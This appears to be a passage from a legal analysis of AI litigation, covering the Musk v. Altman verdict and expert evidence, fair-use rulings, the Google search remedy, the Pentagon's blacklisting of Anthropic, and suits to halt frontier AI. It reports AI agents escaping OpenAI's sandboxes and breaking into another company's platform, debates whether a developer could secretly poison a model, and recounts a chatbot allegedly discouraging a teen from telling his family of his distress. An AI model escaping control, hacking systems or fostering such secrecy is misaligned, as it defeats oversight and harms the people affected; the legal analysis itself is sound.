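The rules treat the two men differently because Musk's fears, justified or not, could explain why he gave the money, while an expert's opinion is evidence that the danger exists. Jurors may find it hard to separate those two uses. They heard about the danger from Musk, who had billions of dollars at stake, and heard less about it than he wanted from a scientist whom OpenAI's lawyers could have cross-examined.

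### Paul Wazzan's estimate

Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, estimated that 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value was due to Musk's contributions. He based the range on four things:

- Musk's share of the money OpenAI had received before he left in 2018;
- the stake that Musk would have held under a share table the founders drew up in 2017;
- Musk's current stake in xAI;
- his contributions other than money.

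Musk used the estimate to claim $134 billion, about 3,500 times what he had donated. OpenAI and Microsoft argued that Wazzan had no accepted method and had picked factors that suited his client. Wazzan's use of xAI is open to that criticism, because Musk's share of one company is at best indirect evidence of what he contributed to another.

Gonzalez Rogers admitted the estimate, writing that the issue was "not whether the Court agrees with Dr. Wazzan" but whether his method was unreliable or lacked enough facts. He had explained why each factor mattered and cited financial literature and his own experience of funding start-ups. She thought the lack of an accepted method was understandable, because Silicon Valley start-ups are hard to value and the facts were unusual. She treated whether he had cherry-picked his factors as a question of how much weight to give his evidence.

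That last step is debatable, because the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 arguably required Gonzalez Rogers to settle that doubt herself. For it she relied on Ninth Circuit decisions from 2013 and 2022, which predate the amendment, although elsewhere in the order she cited *Engilis*, the Ninth Circuit's stricter 2025 decision.

Wazzan's estimate was hardly more testable than a forecast of extinction, but the court admitted it because he had made it himself and could be questioned about each step. This suggests that an expert on AI risk can have an easier time getting their own rough, reasoned estimate into court than a survey of better-known people's estimates. The rule makes some sense for fair trials, but it does not make the more accurate estimate more likely to be admitted.

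The jurors never heard Wazzan because Gonzalez Rogers took evidence on remedies without them. Wazzan had been testifying for an hour when the clerk interrupted to say that the jury had a verdict, according to the Daily Journal. The trial therefore didn't show whether hearing a figure of $134 billion would have raised the jurors' award, as large figures do in experiments on awards.

### Other people's conclusions about OpenAI

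OpenAI wanted jurors to know that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had investigated its conversion in October 2025 and that neither had objected to it. Musk argued that the officials had applied different legal standards and that their decisions would intrude on the jury's role.

Gonzalez Rogers let OpenAI's witnesses mention that they had negotiated with the attorneys general, but not what the officials decided. Nobody from either office was going to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have asked how thorough the investigations were. California's agreement with OpenAI also stated that it had "no impact on any other case".

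This was an important loss for OpenAI because these public officials had reviewed the conversion in dispute. But jurors might have treated the officials' decisions as an answer to the question before the court. Mock jurors do something similar when they assume that a judge has checked an expert's evidence.

The judge treated OpenAI's other endorsement, an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, the same way. The firm had examined the board's 2023 removal of Altman as chief executive, a job he soon regained. OpenAI's witnesses could say that the company had consulted lawyers about these events, but not that a prominent firm had investigated independently. So neither side could present the conclusions of people who would not be in court to defend them.

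She was more willing to let in evidence about the witnesses. Jurors could hear about Musk's interest in xAI, which gave him a financial motive, and about his 2017 trip to the Burning Man festival, which might show how closely he was following the negotiations. She excluded questions about ketamine because OpenAI had no other evidence that Musk had used it. In the second week of the trial, she said that it "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026).

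The witnesses gave jurors plenty of material for that judgement. Brockman had written in his journal that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out. He had also written about how he might make a billion dollars. Musk had called a young OpenAI safety researcher a "jackass" at a staff meeting after the researcher warned him that a race to build artificial general intelligence could be unsafe.

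### Why the jury decided whether Musk had sued too late

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing, so that people do not have to defend themselves over events that witnesses have forgotten. Musk filed his federal suit on 5 August 2024, and the deadline for the charitable trust claim was three years. According to The American Bazaar, he sued too late if the harm occurred before 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second, or 14 November 2021 for the third.

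If a plaintiff had no reason to know about a defendant's wrongdoing when it happened, the time limit for suing can start later, so the jurors had to consider what Musk knew as well as what OpenAI did.

The two sides disagreed about when the breach occurred and when Musk learned of it. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company had existed since 2019. Musk said that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until 2023, when Microsoft's investment led OpenAI to remove the limit on investors' profits. By his account, he sued within two years.

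OpenAI twice asked the judge to end the case on this ground, in a motion to dismiss and at summary judgment. She refused both times because the accounts conflicted and only a trial could settle which was right. The answer could make the rest of the trial unnecessary, and in January she said she would probably have a jury decide the timing first, according to The Republic.

The deadline question was tied to the merits, because to decide when Musk should have sued, the jurors needed at least a rough idea of what he thought he had been promised. A donor who thinks a charity may have a for-profit arm as long as it limits investors' returns would see a breach when the charity removes the limit, while a donor who thinks it may not have a for-profit arm at all should object when it creates one. None of the expert evidence on AI risk could help the jurors determine what Musk thought he had been promised.

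### The verdict

The jurors, six women and three men, heard 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses and saw hundreds of exhibits. The judge gave them 17 pages of instructions, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026), and a form with eight questions. The questions about timing came first, and the answers to them could make the others unnecessary, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026).

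On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The claim against Microsoft failed too. The jurors answered only the timing questions on the verdict form, which is shown in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

The jurors found that Musk's claims came too late, which they could do without deciding whether anyone did anything wrong. Both sides have since read more into the verdict than that. Musk said the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "not facts". Savitt's reading is more plausible in one respect, because the jurors must have rejected Musk's account of the timing, which rested largely on his own testimony.

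The speed of the verdict is hard to interpret. The jurors may have thought the evidence on timing was one-sided, or they may have realized that one answer would let them go home after three weeks. The press coverage includes lawyers' explanations for the verdict but none from jurors. Jurors' explanations would also have limits, since some jurors in the Arizona study inaccurately reported what had happened in the jury room.

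Local reporters at Bay City News asked two chatbots to decide the case, giving each the jury instructions, the verdict form and more than 30 of the reporters' own articles. OpenAI's ChatGPT found that Musk had sued in time and should win, while Musk's own chatbot, Grok, found against him on everything. Each chatbot gave only one answer, based on news articles instead of testimony, so the results are not evidence of who was right.

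Gonzalez Rogers could have asked the jurors to answer all eight questions whatever they decided about timing. Deliberations would have taken longer, perhaps by days, but the jury was there to advise her, and she would have had its view on whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Its answer would also have been the first jury verdict on whether a frontier developer had kept to its founding purpose. The jurors heard weeks of evidence on that question, but their view of it is unknown.

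The trial made much evidence public, and from 4 May anyone could listen to the testimony live on *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026), an audio stream from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, said that OpenAI had won but the worst documents about its governance were now permanently on record.

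### The judge's agreement and the appeal

Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she said substantial evidence supported the verdict and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot. These remarks are better evidence of her own opinion than simple agreement would be, but she made them after hearing the verdict. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that she also said, "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict."

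That promise fits awkwardly with the jury's advisory role. Rule 52 of the federal civil rules requires a judge who uses an advisory jury to find the facts herself, and Diamond told Bloomberg Law that such a verdict technically has "no standing" on appeal. Appeal judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's findings, so Musk could argue that she deferred to the jurors and never properly made any. The obvious reply would be to cite her comments on the strength of the evidence. Musk has already accused her of using the jury as a "fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

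Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, but in reports from the days after the verdict, he had not yet filed the appeal. A party normally can't appeal until the trial court has resolved the whole case, and most of Musk's other claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending. His lawyer Molo planned to ask Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal earlier.

The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because timing is a question of fact, on which appeal judges mostly defer to the trial court. Musk would have a better chance if he could show a legal mistake, for example in what she told the jurors about when the time limit for suing began.

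If Musk succeeded, Gonzalez Rogers might not need another jury. She heard the same witnesses as the jurors and could decide for herself whether his donations had created a charitable trust, a question she once called a toss-up, and whether OpenAI had breached it.

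## Judges' rulings on the economics and security of AI

Judges have already decided several disputes about AI without a jury. Unlike the Oakland jurors, they give written reasons, so readers can check how they handled the technology and the economics. They have considered whether AI-written books will hurt authors, whether chatbots will weaken Google's hold on internet search, whether an AI model is a security risk to the military that uses it, and whether one developer stole another's secrets.

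### Two judges on the market for books

In June 2025 two judges of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled two days apart on whether a company may train a model on copyrighted books without paying the authors. In each case the company claimed fair use. To decide whether copying is fair, a judge weighs its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of the work the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. The judges agreed that training puts books to a very different purpose, which favours the company, but they disagreed about the effect on the market.

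William Alsup, who had held the climate tutorial, ruled first, in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites. It had also bought printed books, torn off the bindings and scanned the pages. Three authors sued. They argued that Claude would help people produce a flood of books competing with theirs, though they did not claim that it had given users copies of their own. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well also leads to competing books, and that copyright does not protect authors from this kind of competition.

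The authors also said they were losing fees for licensing their books as training material. Anthropic argued that a market for such licences was impractical. Alsup accepted that one could develop, but held that the law gives authors no right to it. On his view of the law, even an economist's proof that authors would lose most of their income would not have changed the result.

Vince Chhabria, the judge in charge of the federal Roundup claims, took a different view in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a suit by thirteen authors over Meta's Llama models. He rejected two of their arguments, about copied passages and lost licence fees, as "clear losers", according to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*. The first failed because Llama could not reproduce long passages even when testers tried to make it do so, and the second because Chhabria, like Alsup, thought authors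 had no right to the fees.

But Chhabria thought the flood of competing books mattered a great deal. He found Alsup's comparison to teaching schoolchildren unconvincing because one person with a model can produce far more books than well-taught schoolchildren can. He doubted that famous authors would lose many sales, but thought AI-generated books could stop "the next Agatha Christie" from being noticed, as Publishers Weekly reports.

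Meta won anyway, because the authors had not made this argument in their complaint or in their own request for summary judgment. Chhabria had raised it himself and asked about it repeatedly at the hearing, according to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025). The authors relied mainly on press reports of AI novels on Amazon, while Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the thirteen authors' sales.

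That finding is weak evidence about the harm Chhabria had in mind, since it covers only authors who already had readers. A study of thirteen authors could also easily miss a real loss. If each author's sales varied by about 30% between periods for reasons unrelated to AI, the average for thirteen authors would still vary by about 8% (30% divided by the square root of 13), so the study would usually miss a true loss of 5%. But the plaintiffs offered no study of their own, and Chhabria said he could not decide the case on what he thought should happen, according to Legal Newsline.

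He predicted that authors "will often win" in future cases with better evidence. According to the Mass Law Blog, they would have to show that a particular model can and will produce full-length books in the same genre, that these books reach the market in large numbers, and that readers choose them over human-written ones. Answering each of these questions requires expertise in economics or computer science.

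Chhabria made one economic judgement with little help from experts. He rejected Meta's suggestion that making developers pay for training text would harm the public interest. He reasoned that companies expecting to earn billions would find a way to pay, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

The two judges therefore disagreed mainly about law. Alsup thought sales lost to new, non-copied books did not count, and Chhabria thought they did. Anthropic settled before an appeals court could decide that question afresh. Alsup had ruled that keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use, and he let their copyright holders sue as a group. A jury could ordinarily have awarded $750 to $150,000 a book, or $375 million to $75 billion for roughly 500,000 books. Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to pay about $1.5 billion, which covers only its past use of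 pirated books, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*. In *Kadrey*, the claim that Meta had infringed copyright by downloading pirated books was still pending after the ruling.

### Judge Mehta's forecast for internet search

In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying phone and browser makers to make it the default. To choose a remedy, he had to predict how the market would develop under each option.

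The search market changed while *United States v. Google LLC* was in court. The government sued in 2020, and at the trial in late 2023 no witness described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. At the 2025 remedies hearing, the government's first witness, the computer scientist Greg Durrett, put chatbots at the centre of the case. In his ruling, Mehta (2025) accepted that tens of millions of people were using chatbots to get information they would once have found with a search engine, and he relied on experts who expected chatbots to work increasingly like search engines.

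The government wanted Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and, if necessary, its Android operating system, and to ban its payments for default placement. He refused all three, but barred exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. He thought chatbot companies were already better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, so he was less worried about the payments.

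Mehta also found that a ban on Google's payments would almost certainly hurt the companies that receive them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, depends on Google for most of its revenue, and its finance chief testified about the effects of losing that money. Mehta could consider this indirect effect, of a kind Fuller thought courts would miss, because the affected companies sent witnesses.

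Mehta complained that the case required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", which was not "exactly a judge's forte", Tech Policy Press reports. He called for "humility" in interfering with such a fast-changing market. Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* reports that he also said he would reconsider a payment ban if competition did not recover. The final judgment, issued in December 2025, lasts six years, and a technical committee helps to enforce it. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) describes the judgment's terms.

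Keeping the option to change course is a sensible response to uncertainty, but Mehta's caution still depended on a forecast that chatbots would replace many searches and that companies other than Google would supply enough of those chatbots. Even if he is right about the first part, he could be wrong about the second. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* argues that no AI rival has a customer base close to Google's, and that Google was already adding AI to every product it owns. If this is right, Google will have kept a strong position for several more years before a court considers stronger measures. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

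### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for anything lawful, and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop doing any business with it.

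The department relied on two laws, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on the same day. The courts had to decide whether the government had acted within its legal powers and given the company a fair procedure, and whether it had punished the company for its opinions. They did not have to decide whether Claude was safe to use in war.

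On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The government's main evidence was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. An Anthropic executive answered in a declaration that the company cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has it. To update Claude, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the department and its contractors test before use.

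Instead of rebutting this, the government changed its argument and said the real danger was a future version that Anthropic had secretly "poisoned". It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin therefore did not have to choose between experts. She noted that the government had not explained in its evidence why its own tests would miss hidden faults. Whether tests can reliably find a fault that a developer has deliberately hidden is a hard technical question, and a better-prepared government might have made it harder for her to resolve.

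The government's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin accepted that courts should defer to the government on national security, but found no articulable reason to expect sabotage. She also found that the department had broken its own rules by not explaining why milder measures would fail and by not getting its risk assessment from the intelligence under secretary. Two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government was punishing the company for criticising it in public. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

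Bazelon thought judges could find faults of this kind without studying the science. On the security question, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government, objected that Lin had given too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The two courts applied different laws, but they also interpreted similar facts differently.

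| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or interference the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Anthropic's limits on Claude | The two disputed limits exist only in the contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them | Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude itself |
| Claude's refusals of government requests | One agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem | Restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked more than once |
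| A question about Claude's use in a military operation | An Anthropic executive raised it, and the chief executive confirmed there was no objection | The dispute left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term |

The rulings differ partly because Lin concentrated on whether Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivering it, while the majority also considered whether a model might refuse an order because of how Anthropic had trained it. An army can reasonably worry about refusals, but all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. If such training can make a supplier a security risk, the government could use the same argument against any of them. At the hearing, Katsas said that the department would worry about an unpredictable model even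 without a "kill switch", and Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that opacity is common to AI models.

The majority found only that the department had enough reason to think Claude was dangerous, which is much easier for the government to show than that Claude was in fact dangerous. The same judges had also deferred to the government in April, when they refused to suspend the designation during the case. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had joined the April order, dissented in September.

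The designation the D.C. Circuit upheld still keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain, while Lin's ruling set aside the other designation and the wider ban on business with military contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and neglecting what Congress had said about the threats it had in mind. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018.

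### A suit that ended before any evidence

Judge Lin also dismissed a suit between two AI developers in February 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to get trade secrets, including source code. Lin wrote that xAI had described eight employees leaving for OpenAI at around the same time but no misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

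Judge Lin gave xAI three weeks to rewrite its complaint. The company asked for six months to investigate, but she refused, saying it should have investigated before suing, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The new complaint centred on one engineer, Xuechen Li. On 15 June Lin dismissed it for good. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). She did not think that asking a recruit about past work amounted to encouraging theft.

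The suit never got past the complaint, so Lin made no finding about whether OpenAI has any of xAI's secrets. If it does, the proof is probably in OpenAI's own files, which xAI could have demanded only if its complaint had survived. This rule is hard on plaintiffs who can't see the evidence they need, but without it a company could sue a competitor just to read its confidential documents.

People who suspect that a developer is hiding a safety problem would face the same obstacle and probably need a whistleblower or a leaked document to overcome it. Musk had an advantage in his suit against OpenAI because he had helped to found it and had received many of the relevant emails.

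### Where judges decided the technical question

| Case | Technical or economic question | What decided the case |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* | Will AI-written books take sales from authors? | Alsup held that such losses do not count |
| *Kadrey* | The same | Chhabria held that they count, but the authors had no evidence of them |
| Google | Will chatbots bring competition back to search? | Mehta made a forecast and kept the power to revisit it |
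| Anthropic, San Francisco | Could Anthropic sabotage Claude? | The government left the main technical facts unrebutted |
| Anthropic, Washington | Is Claude a security risk? | The majority deferred to the department |
| xAI | Did OpenAI take xAI's secrets? | The complaint alleged too little |

Only Mehta had to make a forecast from contested testimony, and he couldn't avoid it because he had already found that Google broke the law. He had a long hearing, able lawyers on both sides and witnesses from much of the industry to help him. A judge asked to halt AI development would need at least as much help, and would be forecasting something much less familiar than the search market.

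The other rulings depended on skills that generalist judges use every day, such as noticing that a party has changed its story or has no evidence on a point it needs to prove. Judges can apply those skills only to what the parties bring to court. Chhabria saw an economic argument that the authors' lawyers had missed, but the authors still lost. Federal rules would have let him appoint an economist to study that argument, as another judge had appointed an expert on earthquake faults, but the authors had never made the claim the economist would have tested.

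## Lawsuits to stop, slow or charge for frontier AI development

The copyright, search and military cases concerned AI products that already existed. Since mid-2026, other plaintiffs have asked courts to rule on models that nobody has built yet. One group wants a judge to forbid the leading companies from building them. Another is suing most of the same companies for allegedly agreeing to build them more slowly. Families of people who died after using chatbots mainly want compensation, which could also change what companies build by making mistakes more expensive. The judge or jury would have to decide very different questions in each kind of suit, and in some might never decide how dangerous frontier AI is.

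### The nonprofits' request for a halt

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The order they seek would also keep AI systems from directing research into more capable ones (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026).

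The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- using AI to build better AI, known as recursive self-improvement;
- trying to build artificial general intelligence, or a superintelligence that surpasses people;
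- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that could slip out of their makers' control.

A practice is "unlawful" under this statute if it breaks some other law. Hacking is the one of the five that most easily meets that test. The plaintiffs say that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from OpenAI's protected systems and broke into another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. A judge could decide whether this happened without forecasting anything. The companies could answer that computer-crime laws generally punish people who act knowingly, and that nobody told the agents to hack anything.

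No statute forbids developing superintelligence, so that part of the suit needs a broader legal theory. The plaintiffs argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it harms public health or people's enjoyment of their property, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). To accept this, the judge would have to find that building the models endangers the public before anyone has used them.

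A judge would decide the whole case without a jury. Private plaintiffs can win an injunction or the return of their money under this law, but not damages. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), prosecutors accused a company of misleading homeowners about a mortgage payment plan. California's Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a jury in such a suit, even when prosecutors seek civil penalties. It reasoned that the law's remedies are mainly equitable, and that legislators wrote the ban on "unfair" practices broadly and expected judges to work out what it covers.

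### Executives' warnings as evidence

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens largely with the companies' own warnings. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

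Warnings like these avoid the problem that kept Stuart Russell's opinion on catastrophe out of *Musk v. Altman*. Russell could not pass on other people's estimates, but courts let a plaintiff use a defendant's own statements against it, without showing that a reliable method produced them. A chief executive's remark normally counts as the company's, but only against that company, so Amodei's 25% estimate would not be evidence against Meta. In February 2015, ten months before he and others founded OpenAI, Sam Altman described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, so a judge might not treat that as a statement by OpenAI.

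Admissible warnings can still be poor forecasts. Amodei's figure covers everything that might go wrong with AI, including what governments and other developers do, so the judge cannot tell from it how much an order against five American groups would reduce the danger. The companies could also argue that developers in China would carry on.

### Standing and other obstacles

Lawyers doubt that anyone can sue to prevent an AI disaster before it happens, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. The first difficulty is standing. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work because of the threat from AI.

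That may be enough in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health* (2023), the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy, apart from preparing the lawsuit. The argument would probably fail in federal court, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in a 2024 case about an abortion drug that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing".

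Even with standing, the plaintiffs would need to persuade the judge to issue an injunction. California judges may decline to do so under this law if it would require them to do a regulator's job or settle complex economic policy. The requested order gives a judge grounds to decline, because someone would have to decide which models count as more capable and when the danger had passed.

Judges have also traditionally refused to stop a threatened harm unless it is very likely. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), Illinois's Supreme Court upheld an order to close a hazardous-waste landfill and remove the waste. The landfill had not yet poisoned anyone, but the majority thought that harm was highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but argued that a lower probability should be enough when the potential harm is severe. Whether a judge adopts his view could matter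 more to the nonprofits than which forecaster the judge believes, because a 25% chance of disaster is not "highly probable" but could be enough under Ryan's approach.

### States that want outside oversight

Some state governments have asked for narrower orders. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's consumer-protection law, and in September he asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. On 14 October eight more states filed separate suits that share lawyers and long passages of text, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

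A state enforcing its own consumer law does not have to show that it lost money. The states' main claim is that OpenAI told parents its products were safe when it had reason to know otherwise. That claim is also easier to decide than the nonprofits', because a court can compare the company's statements with its internal records, as the New Mexico jury did with Meta.

The orders go well beyond that claim. A judge who found that OpenAI had misled parents could make the company correct what it tells them, but would have less reason to restrict its research. To enforce the condition about human values, the judge would also need a test for it, and AI researchers have not agreed on one. The connection is closer in Iowa's suit because it includes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

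After Florida filed its motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The motion may not have been the reason. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing for a second time after its agents again escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running them.

### Subscribers who object to a slowdown

On 18 September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, which leaves subscribers with worse products for their money. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the alleged agreement took place mostly on 12 September. Amodei published an essay that day calling for the industry to slow down, and the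 heads of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, but *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that no judge had certified them as a class by early October.

Plaintiffs first have to prove an agreement. Competitors can legally act alike if each decides independently, and since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) judges have dismissed complaints that describe only parallel behaviour. Public praise for a competitor's essay is weak evidence of a deal. Amodei had suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for safety talks, and Altman may have strengthened the evidence a little by replying that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work. But he was talking about ways to give the public confidence in safety, which need not involve slowing down.

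If the case reached a jury, the jurors might never consider whether a slowdown makes AI safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court held that antitrust defendants cannot argue that competition itself is harmful, and that anyone who thinks so should ask Congress for an exemption. Jurors could believe every warning in the nonprofits' complaint and still find for the subscribers. The companies would need a different defense, such as that shared safety standards produce better products and attract more customers.

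The subscribers do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Antitrust law protects such lobbying. Their lead lawyer warns that AI will escape human control if companies set the rules through private agreements.

To set damages, jurors would need an economist's estimate of how good the models would have become without the slowdown. If the agreement cost ten million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, the loss would be $120 million, which antitrust law triples to $360 million. An estimate of $5 a month would raise the tripled award to $1.8 billion. Nobody can observe the faster progress that supposedly would have happened.

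The nonprofits and the subscribers want opposite things, but a company could satisfy both by slowing down on its own or under a court order, without making any agreement with its competitors. A joint settlement would be riskier, because if the companies ended the nonprofits' suit by promising one another to slow down, the subscribers could offer that promise as evidence.

### Families who sue over chatbots

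Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. In Raine and Raine (2025), *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, they allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from letting his family see his distress. They blame features of the GPT-4o model that they say were deliberate, such as its memory for personal details, its imitation of human empathy and its tendency to agree with users. OpenAI answered that Adam had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used the chatbot, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

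The Raines want damages and an order requiring safeguards, and they have demanded a jury. Jurors would decide the negligence, product-liability and wrongful-death claims, and the judge would decide the equitable claim, which is under California's Unfair Competition Law. When a case has both kinds of claim, federal judges normally let the jury decide first, but California judges may decide the equitable claim first, and their findings can then bind the jury.

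A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families have to prove that OpenAI was careless if ChatGPT is a service, as the company argues, but not if it is a product, because they can then rely on strict liability. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once plaintiffs in California show that a product's design caused an injury, its maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If jurors found the two sides' experts equally convincing on that point, they would therefore have to find against the developer, whereas in a negligence claim evenly balanced evidence would mean that the family loses.

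Even under the negligence test, the safeguard the Raines describe is simple. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Jurors do not need to understand how a model works to ask why the company used this technology to protect copyright but not teenagers, though OpenAI could answer that cutting off a distressed person may also be dangerous.

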